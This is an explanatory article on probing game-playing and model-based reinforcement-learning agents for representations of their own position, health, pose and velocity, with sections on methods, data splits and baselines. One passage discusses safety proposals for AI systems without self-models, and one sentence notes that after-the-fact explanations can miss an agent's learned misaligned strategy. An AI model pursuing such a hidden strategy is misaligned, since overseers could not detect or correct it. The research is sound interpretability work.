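# Probing game-playing and model-based agents for representations of their own state

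## What it means to read an agent's own state from its network

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by trial and error. When the program is a neural network that plays a game or moves a simulated body, each decision depends on hundreds or thousands of numbers inside the network, and researchers can record them all. Probing means training a small, separate model to predict a chosen fact from those numbers. The fact is often about the agent's surroundings, such as the layout of the walls, but it can also be about the agent itself, such as its location, its health, what it carries or how its limbs are bent. If a probe predicts such a fact well, the network contains information about the agent's own state, but it is harder to say what else follows.

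### Agents, memory and world models

An agent is a trained network that receives observations from a game or simulated world, such as screen images or lists of sensor readings, and chooses actions in it, such as stepping forward or turning left. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, a number that training pushes the agent to accumulate. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. An episode is one run from start to reset.

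A chessboard shows a player nearly everything that matters. In many other settings a single observation leaves out something relevant, and the agent needs memory. This condition is partial observability. Murphy's example is an agent in a maze that receives only the view ahead. An image of a door could come from many different places, each of which may call for a different action, so the current image is a poor guide on its own. One remedy is to feed the network its last few images together, but anything older is then lost. A recurrent network does better. It carries a vector of activations from one time step to the next, the hidden state, which serves as its memory. In Murphy's notation,

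$z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$,

where $z$ is the agent's internal state, $a$ the action, $o$ the observation and $SU$ the state-update function. The policy then picks the next action from $z_{t+1}$. Training shapes the update, and nobody assigns meanings to the entries of the vector, which is why finding out what they contain takes an experiment. (The name is a little unfortunate. Writers on partial observability also use "hidden state" for the true state of the environment, which the agent cannot observe. In work on probing it normally means the network's memory.)

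An agent is model-free if training adjusts its choice of actions directly, without teaching it to predict what the environment will do. A model-based agent also has a world model, a learned network that predicts how the environment will change under given actions. Murphy says the main motive for using one is to reduce how many interactions the agent needs, since model-free methods may need many to find a good policy, and a learned model allows the agent to plan. Many world models compress the current situation into a compact vector, the latent state, and predict from that. In one common design, the recurrent state-space model, the latent state has a deterministic part and a random part. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026) describes the random part as a compact belief about whatever the agent cannot observe.

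Researchers can fit probes to model-free and model-based agents in much the same way, because both produce a vector at every time step. However, a model-free agent's hidden state is shaped mostly by training for reward, while a world model's latent state is shaped mostly by training for accurate prediction.

### A recorded walk through a maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduces Memory Maze, an environment that conveniently illustrates the whole procedure. It places an agent in a randomly generated maze with several coloured objects. At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the view ahead, and the colour of the image's border indicates which object to find. Touching the right object earns a reward of 1 and sets a new target. The layout stays fixed for the whole episode, which in the smallest maze lasts 1,000 steps,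 or a little over four minutes of play. An agent that remembers the layout and keeps track of its own position can take the shortest path to an object it has already passed, while an agent without memory has to search again each time.

The image contains no map or coordinates, but the simulator has to track the exact position of the agent's avatar to draw it, and can save that position at every step. If a researcher runs a trained recurrent agent through the maze and saves its hidden state at the same steps, one episode yields a thousand pairs, each with a vector from the network (2,048 numbers in the Memory Maze benchmark) and a true position from the simulator. A probe is a small model trained on many such pairs to predict the position from the vector. It can be as simple as the single linear layer in *CORA* (2026), a work on memory in reinforcement learning, or as large as the four-layer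 network that Pasukonis and colleagues used.

The agent's network stays frozen throughout. Pasukonis and colleagues call it crucial that no training signal flows from the probe back into the network, so that the probe can only decode information that is already there. The researcher then tests the probe on episodes not used to train it. If its predictions beat suitable baselines, such as the same probe trained on the raw images, the position is decodable from the hidden state.

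Pasukonis and colleagues probed for the wall layout and object locations, not the agent's position; they gave the probe the agent's true position as an extra input. The same procedure could test for self-location if position were the probe's target instead of an input.

A self-related variable is a fact about the agent's own body or avatar, such as its position, health, pose, velocity or carried objects. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, extracted 200 yes-or-no features from the engine of a team game called Capture the Flag, including "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" The "I" in these questions is the researchers' wording, since the network they probed produces controller movements and no sentences. The answers came from the game engine.

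An agent's "own" state here means the state of its figure inside the game, such as the position and health that the simulator tracks. It excludes facts about the network as software, such as its size or the computer it runs on, because an agent in a maze gets no evidence about them.

### What the screen gives away

How much we learn from a successful probe depends on what the agent could have taken straight from its latest observation. A first-person game shows the view from the avatar's eyes, so the image doesn't directly show where the avatar is. The agent has to work out its position by combining its own movements with landmarks over many steps. But a game's designer can accidentally make the position easy to infer. Pasukonis and colleagues point out that DMLab, an older set of 3D tasks, has a skyline in the background that makes it trivial for an agent to locate itself.

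In a third-person game, the avatar is one of many objects on the screen. In the Atari game Pong, the agent's paddle is a bright bar at one edge of the picture, as visible as the ball or the opponent's paddle. A network that encodes where things are on the screen will encode the paddle's position too. The bar can be identified as the agent's only by how it responds to the agent's actions, which a single image can't show. Pasukonis and colleagues remark that the tasks in an existing probe benchmark for Atari games require almost no memory.

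Many environments fall between the two. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 cells in which an agent must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The agent observes a small window of cells around itself, its inventory, and internal states such as health, hunger and fatigue. A probe that recovers health from the agent's hidden state may only be recovering a number the agent has just observed. The window looks much the same in many places, however, so the agent has to keep track of how far it has travelled to know its position. Decoding position would therefore be more informative than decoding health with the same accuracy.

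### Why researchers ask

One reason to probe an agent for its own state is debugging. An agent that scores badly in a large maze may have lost track of its position, kept track of its position but not the objects, or kept track of both and still navigated poorly. The score is the same in each case, but probing for each variable separately can help to tell the cases apart. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make a related point about agents that succeed. We can safely infer from a high score in Pong that the agent returns the ball, but in an open-ended task many strategies earn a good enough reward, so we can't tell from the score which of them the agent has learned.

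Another reason to probe an agent's network is to compare it with animals. Neuroscientists have long recorded neurons in moving animals and tried to decode the animals' location from the recordings. Simmons-Edler and colleagues apply similar tools to an artificial agent, and they note that most animals, including insects, keep some track of their position relative to a starting point. One advantage of an artificial network is that the experimenter can record every unit at every step, however long the episode. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that findings from small recurrent networks could then be tested in insects, for which there are conflicting theories of navigation.

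In AI safety, this question matters for proposals to build systems that have no model of themselves. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probabilities of answers instead of acting, and they define it as having "no built-in situational awareness and no persistent goals". An agent typically has a persistent internal state that holds its goals, its defining attributes and its situation in the environment. They argue that such a state may give rise to hidden, misaligned goals, so the Scientist AI starts afresh with every query. Steven Byrnes's 2019 forum post *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a world model that contains no concept of "me". It contrasts this with a traditional reinforcement-learning agent, which has a special concept of its own actions. A commenter replied that he could not see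 how anyone would tell in advance whether a system was self-unaware, and Byrnes conceded that one of his own examples was doubtful. Probing is relevant to that objection because it examines the trained network instead of relying on the design. It is a weak check, however, because representing an avatar's coordinates is far from having situational awareness, and a probe can only find what its labels describe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a formal safety case for the Scientist AI, which rests on stated assumptions, along with experiments to test those assumptions.

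### Present, used, and represented as one's own

A successful probe can suggest three claims about the agent that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the information is present in the agent's internal state. Jaderberg and colleagues say that an agent has "knowledge" of a feature if logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, accurately models the feature from that state. This is acceptable as a technical definition, but in ordinary speech knowledge can guide action, and their definition does not require that. A network that preserves much of its input will contain many facts that it does not use in its decisions. A failed probe also does not prove that the information is absent. Pasukonis and colleagues found a linear probe too weak to extract features such as the wall layout from the recurrent state, so they used a larger probe.

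Recordings alone cannot show that the agent uses the information, because that is a causal claim, so the experimenter has to intervene. In the maze, the experimenter would change the hidden state so that the probe's reading shifts from one corridor to the next, while disturbing as little else as possible, and then check whether the agent turns where it should from the new position. If the agent behaves exactly as before, the information the probe found probably does not affect its choice of action, at least not in the form the probe reads.

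The strongest claim is that the agent has a self-model, meaning a representation that it uses as being about itself. Showing that an agent uses information about its own state does not establish this. A car's cruise control continuously registers the car's speed and acts on it, but hardly anyone would say that it represents the speed as its own.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which each agent has a state with three possible values, which appears in its input only at the first step. Linear probes read that state from the agent's memory without error at all ten steps, and after two rounds of messages they read the other agent's state almost as well. The agent's memory therefore carries both states, and the experimenters labeled one of them "self". The probes' accuracy does not show whether anything inside the network makes the same distinction.

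A system can also have accurate information about itself without recognizing that the information is about itself. Byrnes imagines a predictor that runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and has learned from news stories that an AI project is using that machine. The predictor might describe the project correctly, and even forecast what it will do next, without identifying the project as itself.

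## Which facts about itself an agent's network could carry, and how they get there

Before probing an agent, a researcher has to choose a fact to look for and ask how it could have reached the network's activations. How the fact got there affects how much we can learn from a successful probe, as the contrast between health and position in ForageWorld showed.

### Five routes into the activations

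The simplest route is direct display, where the current observation contains the fact. It may be shown by a health bar on a screen or by a proprioceptive sensor, which measures something about the body itself, such as the angle of a joint. A fact can also be displayed without a gauge. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models of Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND, for the position of the player's paddle in Breakout. Linear probes reached an R² above 0.999, but a probe on the raw pixels scored 0.9989. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.) For the ball's horizontal position, the raw pixels scored −1.31, against 0.85 for IRIS. The paddle slides along a fixed row, which probably makes it much easier to read from pixels than a small ball that can be anywhere.

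An agent can sometimes infer a fact about itself that its view doesn't show directly. If it has learned during training where a distinctive tower stands, it can work out its own rough location when it sees the tower. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) describes a maze whose opposite branches look nearly identical except for a few visual cues. An agent without memory could tell the branches apart only while a cue was in view.

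Without landmarks, the agent has to accumulate evidence over time. *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position* (2018) compares this process, called path integration, to walking in a dark room. You start from a known position $x_0$ and add up your own movements:

$x_T = x_0 + \Delta x_1 + \dots + \Delta x_T$.

When an agent tracks its position by adding up its movements, any error in measuring a movement stays in the sum. An experiment in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) shows how to check that an agent does this. The agent moves along a track and has to stop at a reward area, which in one version has no visible marker. Trained agents probably weren't just counting time steps, because each step forward covered a random distance and they still stopped accurately at speeds they had not met in training.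 An agent can track its direction in the same way, by adding up its turns. *The Role of Idiothetic Signals, Landmarks, and Conjunctive Representations* describes a network model of the brain cells that track which way an animal's head points. The experimenters rotated the simulated animal on the spot and switched off its vision halfway through. A linear regression could still decode a changing heading from the network, but the decoded heading turned at only 71% of the true speed.

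It is easy to misjudge which facts an agent has to accumulate. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross unfamiliar houses without vision. These agents did not have to work out their own position, because a sensor added up their movements and gave them their position and heading relative to the start at every step. The input did not include the layout of the walls, so the agents would have to accumulate that over time.

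A network can also carry a fact because its designers made that fact a training target. The recurrent network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* receives only velocity as input, and training penalizes the squared distance between the true position and the position decoded from the network's output. Simmons-Edler and colleagues added a similar auxiliary loss to some of their ForageWorld agents. The network still has to get the information from its inputs, so a training target always works together with another route. Finding position in such a network mainly confirms that the training worked, and is little evidence of whether an agent trained only on reward would learn to track its position.

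The last route is the agent's own action. The network computes its choice from its activations, so those activations must contain information about what the agent is about to do. This is one reason to expect that a probe can predict movement, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found for an agent playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Actions can also be evidence about the present. The agents of Wijmans and colleagues have no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their memory identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, where guessing would give 50%. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent can infer that it has probably hit something if it tries to move forward and its measured movement is abnormal.

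### What a network cannot add

All of these routes obey a limit from information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the notation of Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, the information that a representation $R$ carries about a target $T$ is

$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$,

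where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the target beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once we know the representation. The data-processing inequality states that for any function $c$,

$I(T;c(R)) \le I(T;R)$.

Processing can lose information about the target, but it can't add any.

An agent's activations $h_t$ are a function of its observations so far, its past actions and any random noise $\varepsilon$ in the network. For any fact $s$ about the agent, then,

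$I(s;h_t) \le I(s;\,o_{1:t},\,a_{1:t-1},\,\varepsilon)$.

The formula lists the actions separately because many agents sample them from a probability distribution. The observations may not reveal which action was chosen, yet it affects where the avatar goes. A network that receives its last action as an input can use that information. The weights don't appear in the formula because they are fixed once training ends and are part of the function itself, but they still matter a great deal. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house, its weights became good at interpreting inputs from that house. The agent learned the shortest paths there and always reached its goal, but it never reached its goal in new houses.

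Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in any of a corridor's eight cells, and its view reveals only which half it is in. Specifying its position takes three bits, and the view provides one. A network without memory can therefore carry at most one bit about position, and no probe on it, however large, can identify the right cell more than a quarter of the time. A recurrent network could carry all three bits if the agent started at a known end and the network tracked every step. If a probe on the memoryless network identified the right cell 90% of the time, the researcher should suspect a leak, such as an unnoticed shadow in the image.

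The inequality seems to make probing rather pointless. Pimentel and colleagues drew nearly that conclusion about language models: a network's representation of a sentence can't contain more about its grammar than the sentence does, so probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all". Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain what this leaves out. An encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, but only to a reader with unlimited computing power. They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors:

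$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$.

The first term is the smallest average error (measured as negative log-likelihood) that a permitted predictor can achieve without seeing $X$, and the second is the smallest it can achieve with $X$. Processing can increase usable information in this sense, as decrypting a message does. *Conditional probing* (2021) concludes that measuring mutual information isn't the goal of probing.

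I think this is right for agents too, and it clarifies what training does. Training changes which parts of the input history the network keeps, and in what format. The Breakout ball's position is an example of a change in format. It was in the pixels all along, but a simple probe could read it only after IRIS had processed them.

### Six facts worth looking for

The likely routes differ a good deal from one self-related variable to another.

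Whether a network could carry the agent's position depends on the choice of coordinates as well as the camera view. Suppose an agent starts each episode at a random point in a new maze, with no indication of where it is on the map. It can learn how far it has moved from its start, but it can't learn its distance from the corner of the map unless exploring gives it some evidence, such as the sight of an outer wall. Without such evidence, a probe that predicted this distance well would suggest a mistake in the experiment.

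Health usually appears in the observation as a number or a bar, and keeping that information is useful to the agent. In ForageWorld, for example, the reward depends on whether health, food, drink and energy are above half their maximum. Decoding health is interesting only when the observation doesn't show it and the agent has to add up damage and recovery from memory. Shrinking and cropping a screen can remove a display that human players see, so the image that enters the network is worth checking.

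Games often show what an agent is carrying, in an inventory or as an icon, like flag status in Capture the Flag. Otherwise the agent has to remember picking the object up. Even then, the object may be predictable from the current view, because an agent with a key tends to be near a door. A convincing test would compare moments that look the same but differ in what the agent is carrying.

Many simulated robots get their pose, the arrangement of the body's parts, directly from joint sensors. An agent with only a camera must infer pose from the image, which is harder, especially when a limb is out of view.

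A single still frame doesn't show velocity, so without a speed sensor the network needs at least two frames, or memory. A probe that reads two states can easily recover velocity even if neither state encodes it. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes a small world model of an agent that moves between two rooms, always by a fixed multiple of its chosen actions. A probe recovered the summed action from two consecutive latent states with an R² of 0.92. The latent states encode position almost linearly, so subtracting one from the other gives the displacement. The result therefore doesn't show that either state alone contains the velocity.

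Near-future movement is the easiest fact to over-interpret. The action the network is about to choose implies the next step, and in a narrow corridor the walls may make the next ten steps obvious. Predicting the agent's path is more informative before a junction, where its position and heading leave several paths open.

| Variable | Likely routes | A positive result is expected when | It would be surprising when |
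|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Direct display; landmarks; accumulation | The avatar is on screen or its coordinates are an input | The layout is new, there are no landmarks, and the start was long ago |
| Health | Direct display | A bar or number is in the input | The agent must add up damage from memory |
| Carried objects | Direct display; accumulation | An inventory is in the input | The object vanished from view long ago and the surroundings give no clue |
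| Pose | Direct display; inference from an image | Joint angles are an input | Only a camera is available and the limb is out of view |
| Velocity | Direct display; accumulation; own action | There is a speed sensor, or the probe gets two time steps | The probe gets one time step and an outside force has moved the body |
| Near-future movement | Own action | The probe predicts the next step | The probe predicts a choice several decisions away |

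Any of these facts can also be a training target, so it is worth checking all of an agent's losses before treating a successful probe as surprising.

### Labels from an Atari's memory

Early work on game agents mostly involved facts shown directly on the screen. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark for comparing image encoders, networks that turn a screen image into a short vector. Scoring an encoder required the true state of each game. An Atari 2600 keeps its state in 128 bytes of memory, which the emulator exposes but does not label. Anand and colleagues identified 308 variables across 22 games by using machine code that hobbyists had published with explanatory comments.

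The agent localization category has 39 variables, which give the screen coordinates of any figure that the player's actions control. Other facts about the agent fall under different categories. The oxygen meter in the submarine game Seaquest is grouped with the scores and clocks, and the direction Ms. Pacman faces is under "miscellaneous".

"Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari" trained a linear classifier for each variable on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others. It reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. On agent localization, always guessing the most common value scored 0.12, and an encoder with random weights scored 0.31. The paper's method, ST-DIM, which learns by matching consecutive frames without labels or rewards, scored 0.58. An encoder trained on the labels themselves scored 0.81. A probe can therefore get quite a lot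 of information about the agent's location from a random network, as we should expect when that location is visible on the screen.

In the game Boxing, probes of ST-DIM's representation scored 0.56 for the player's horizontal position and 0.51 for the opponent's. For vertical position, they scored 0.37 and 0.38, respectively. The encoder trained only on images, so nothing in its training marked either boxer as the one under control. For agent localization, the benchmark's labels specify which boxer is the agent.

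Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained by reinforcement learning, which did worse than random networks, with a mean F1 of 0.27 against 0.38 over all categories. In Pong the trained agent scored 0.09 and the random network 0.10, although agents trained in this way won by the maximum 21 points. Training for reward probably discards some of the game's state, but these scores may overstate the loss. Anand and colleagues call the result preliminary, and their classifier treats each of a byte's 256 values as a separate class, so missing by one pixel counts the same as missing by the whole screen, though a good player may not need exact coordinates.

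Later researchers have reused the labels and found some of their limits. Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, hid 40% of each image behind random noise. ST-DIM's agent-localization score fell from 0.58 to 0.26, but it recovered to 0.52 when the encoder was also trained on masked images. By the data-processing inequality, the masked images must have contained enough information for the higher score, so most of the drop came from how the first encoder processed them. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, found that raw bytes are not always usable as positions. Kangaroo, for instance, stores the player's height partly as a category code. A probe can fail on such a label even if the network encodes the position well. OCAtari instead converts memory into ordinary coordinates for 44 games. Zhang's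 2026 study of world models took its true values from the original labels.

### The submarine that ran out of air

In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface to refill its oxygen, and a bar at the bottom of the screen shows how much is left. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, trained an agent on at least 40 million frames, and it never learned to surface. They applied a saliency method to the frames before it died from lack of oxygen. Such methods highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter for a network's output. The heatmap had no direct response on the oxygen bar. They suggest that the agent may never have connected the shrinking bar with the end of the episode.

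That is plausible and fits the behaviour, but the heatmap adds little evidence about whether the network represents the oxygen level. Grad-CAM calculates how sensitive the chosen action's score is to each feature map in the network's last image-processing layer. It then adds the maps together, weighted by that sensitivity, and stretches the result over the screen. The oxygen bar could stay dark if the network represented the oxygen level but the level made no difference to the action. It could also stay dark if oxygen mattered only below some threshold, since the method measures sensitivity at the current input.

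The heatmaps were also hard to interpret. Weitkamp and colleagues report that some highlighted everything in Pong except the ball, and that others in Seaquest looked random. The heatmap for the oxygen death had a prominent vertical stripe at the top of the screen that they found hard to explain. Because the bright areas are hard to explain, a dark area is only weak evidence that the agent ignored that part of the screen. Delfosse and colleagues cite evidence that such after-the-fact explanations can fail to reveal that an agent has learned a misaligned strategy, even in a game as simple as Pong.

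Training a probe to predict Seaquest's oxygen meter from the agent's activations would address the question more directly, and the Atari benchmark has the label needed to do it. If the probe succeeded even though the heatmap was blank, the most likely explanation would be that the agent represented the oxygen level but had never learned to act on it.

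## Fitting a probe and choosing the baselines it must beat

Fitting the oxygen probe for Seaquest would be quick, because a linear probe is tiny compared with the agent. Most of the work is collecting suitable data and deciding what to compare the probe's score with.

### Recording and preparing the data

As in the maze example, the researcher saves the frozen network's activations alongside the simulator's variables, and both must describe the same moment. Simulators usually return a new state after each action, so it is easy to accidentally pair the activations from before a step with the state from after it. This mistake does little harm when the label is position, which is only shifted by one step, but after a sudden change, such as picking up a key, it mislabels the frame that matters most. The observations, actions and step numbers are also worth saving because several baselines need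 them.

The recordings should cover varied situations. If the agent walks the same route in every episode, its position and the time since the start always change together, and no probe can separate them. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps in each of three simple physics simulations, using random actions meant to reach a broad range of states. For a game-playing agent, however, random actions can lead to situations it never meets when it chooses its own actions.

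The researcher must also choose which layer to probe. The hidden state is the natural place to look for remembered facts, while an early image-processing layer is more likely to preserve whatever is on the screen. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports separate scores for each of the Sokoban agent's three layers, alongside a baseline. Trying ten layers on the test data and reporting only the best one will overstate the result, because part of the best score is luck. It is safer to report every layer, or to choose one on separate validation episodes.

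If the submarine is short of air in only 5% of frames, a probe can achieve a low average error while almost never predicting a shortage. Researchers usually address this by giving the rare class more weight during training or dropping some of the common frames. The test data should keep its natural proportions, or the researcher should state the new ones, because some scores depend on them. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists class imbalance handling, regularization, early stopping and the split between training and test data among the choices that affect a probe's score. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* therefore recommends stating the protocol wherever anyone compares probe scores, even within a single paper.

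### Keeping episodes whole

Two successive frames of a game are almost identical, and so are their hidden states. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of all frames to the training set, about 96% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in it. A probe with hundreds of weights can then memorize particular moments and repeat the label of a neighbouring frame, without learning anything that would work in a new episode.

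Splitting a probe's data by frames can produce a large spurious effect. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026), which probes world models for velocity, describes an early version of its experiment that split the data this way. The R² for velocity was about 0.86, purely because of leakage between neighbouring frames. The final version splits by episodes.

Training on the first part of each episode and testing on the rest can leave much of the leakage between training and test data in place. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three splits for a network that separates the colours of surfaces from the lighting in film scenes. Image quality on the test set was 17.65 decibels with a random split, 17.28 when the network was trained on the past of each scene and tested on its future, and 16.16 when it was tested on entirely new scenes. The chronological split kept three quarters of the random split's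 inflation because the same characters, materials and lighting persist through a scene.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues used this kind of split in ForageWorld, fitting their decoders on the first 75% of each episode and testing them on the last 25%. Because their agents return to places they have already visited, a decoder could learn to match the view beside a particular lake to its coordinates, then give the right answer when the agent comes back. ForageWorld generates a new arena for every episode, so testing on whole held-out episodes would rule this out.

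When levels can recur, the researcher should hold out levels too. For the Sokoban agent, the training data came from 3,000 episodes and the test data from 1,000 episodes on a separate set of levels. *CORA* avoids the problem by taking only the final hidden state from each of 1,000 environments.

Keeping episodes whole also gives a more accurate idea of how much data there is. Fifty episodes of 1,000 steps contain 50,000 frames but only fifty independent runs, so error bars should come from resampling episodes.

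### The two standard probes

Logistic regression is the usual choice for a yes-or-no fact. It turns a weighted sum of the activations $h$ into a probability:

$p = P(y = 1 \mid h) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$.

Here $w$ contains one weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant. Fitting means choosing the values that minimize

$-\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$.

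The first part is large when the probe gives a low probability to the true answer. The second penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data.

For a quantity such as a coordinate, ridge regression predicts $\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$ and minimizes

$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$.

The ForageWorld hidden state has 512 entries, so a ridge probe for one coordinate has 512 weights and a constant. The researcher picks the penalty $\lambda$ by trying several values on validation episodes, and usually rescales all activations to a similar range first so that the penalty affects them equally. For headings, the probe predicts the sine and cosine instead of degrees, because 359 and 1 degrees are nearly the same direction but far apart as numbers.

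### What each score hides

| Score | Definition | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | The chance that a random positive frame gets a higher probe output than a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5 | How many alarms are false when positives are rare |
| F1 | $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of alarms that are correct and $R$ the share of positives found | How well the probe does on negatives; the effect of the chosen threshold |
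| RMSE | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}$, in the variable's own units | Whether the error is large for this environment; whether a few big misses caused it |
| R² | $1 - \sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2 / \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2$, where $\bar{y}$ is the average | The size of the error in cells or metres |

If 10 of 1,000 frames are positive, a probe that flags 9 of them and a tenth of the negatives can have an AUC of about 0.95, even though 99 of the 108 frames it flags are negative.

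R² depends on how far the agent travels. If a probe has an RMSE of 3 cells, R² is 0.99 when the agent's position has a standard deviation of 30 cells, but only 0.44 when the standard deviation is 4. An agent that explores widely can appear to represent its position more accurately even when the probe's errors are the same size. It is best to report both R² and RMSE.

An average over an episode can also hide changes over time. Pasukonis and colleagues found that the error for the maze layout starts high, when the agent has seen almost nothing, and falls as it explores. Their benchmark averages only steps 500 to 1,000, where the error is stable. For self-location by path integration, we would expect the error to grow over time instead, so plotting error against step number helps show which process is producing it.

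### Linear and nonlinear probes

A fact is linearly accessible if some weighted sum of the activations predicts it well. This matters because the next layer of a network also begins by taking weighted sums, so it could extract the fact in one step. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network. With one hidden layer, it computes $W_2\, g(W_1 h)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, and $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero.

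Nonlinear probes can recover information that linear ones miss. In a controlled test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of a simulated cart and pole through an invertible nonlinear scrambling. Linear decoders then recovered the state poorly, while nonlinear decoders still reached an R² of 1. Pasukonis and colleagues found the linear probe too weak because it could not combine the hidden state with the agent's position, and accuracy rose with each added layer up to four.

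A strong probe may learn to compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the representation. A large image-recognition network trained on raw screenshots will learn to find the avatar, but we wouldn't say that the screenshots represent its position. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that if a representation has lost no information from the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

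Even a linear probe can compute something the network does not. If a network stores each of the agent's last twenty movements in separate entries of its hidden state and never adds them up, a linear probe can do the addition and recover the displacement perfectly. This explanation is less plausible over many hundreds of steps, because a hidden state of fixed size has little room for so many separate records.

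Pimentel and colleagues favour the strongest available probe because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present. That suits questions about presence, but most claims about agents concern what the network has computed and could use, and a simple probe is better evidence for those. Fitting both takes little effort. In the two-room world model, a ridge probe recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.9977 and a two-layer network reached 0.9994, so almost all of the position information was linearly accessible. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that the information is present but not linearly accessible, or that the stronger probe computed much of the answer itself.

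### Five baselines and the mistakes they catch

Any probe should at least beat a constant guess, which is the most common answer for categories and the average for quantities. *CORA* tested whether an agent remembered seeing a ball or a key, and because 516 of the 1,000 cases were balls, always guessing "ball" was right 51.6% of the time. A constant guess can score much higher than that. It is 80.8% accurate on wall layouts in Memory Maze, so a probe with 80% accuracy would give no evidence that the agent represents the layout.

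The input baseline tests whether a fact is already visible on the screen, but a linear probe can score poorly even on pixels that plainly show the answer, as with the Breakout ball. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes language models for signs that they trained on test questions, compares its probes with the strongest classifier it can build from surface differences. The equivalent for a game agent is to train a small image network on the observations as well. If the linear input baseline matches the probe on activations, the agent's network has not made the fact easier for a linear probe to read. If only the image network matches it, the agent's network may have extracted the fact from the current view, so the result is not evidence of memory.

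An action-history baseline is a probe trained on the agent's past actions and the step number. It measures how well a fact can be predicted from the agent's routine. For example, an agent that always finds the key around step 300 will usually be carrying it at step 400, so a probe could predict this from a hidden state that tracks only the approximate step number. If a probe on the hidden state only matches the baseline, a record of time and actions could account for its score. The network may still represent the fact, since position, for instance, can be computed by adding up past movements.

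*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter version of this check. Its probes predict whether hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will pass a later test, and early states pass more often than late ones. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position in the sequence, so a probe cannot beat the control using position alone. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. For an agent, the researcher would shuffle labels among episodes at the same step number.

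The untrained-network baseline measures what the architecture and its inputs provide without any learning. The Atari scores showed how much of an image random weights can preserve, and a random recurrent network also mixes its recent inputs into its hidden state. The untrained network must receive the same experience as the trained one. If it chose its own actions, it would go to different places, and the two scores would not be comparable. Wijmans and colleagues therefore moved an untrained agent along the trained agent's path and used the resulting memory. How much an untrained network improves on a constant or chance baseline varies greatly between tasks. A four-layer probe on an untrained world model in Memory Maze barely improved on the constant baseline of 80.8%, whereas the random-weight agent that Jaderberg and colleagues probed in Capture the Flag did considerably better than chance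 on some features.

Shuffling the targets reveals when a probe is fitting noise or the experiment contains errors. The shuffling method matters because hidden states and labels both change slowly within an episode, and shuffling single frames destroys that pattern. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead swaps the labels of whole sequences. On a task in which small networks track whether a running count is odd or even, probes trained on the true labels scored between 0.9997 and 1.000, while the shuffled controls averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, against an expected 0.5.

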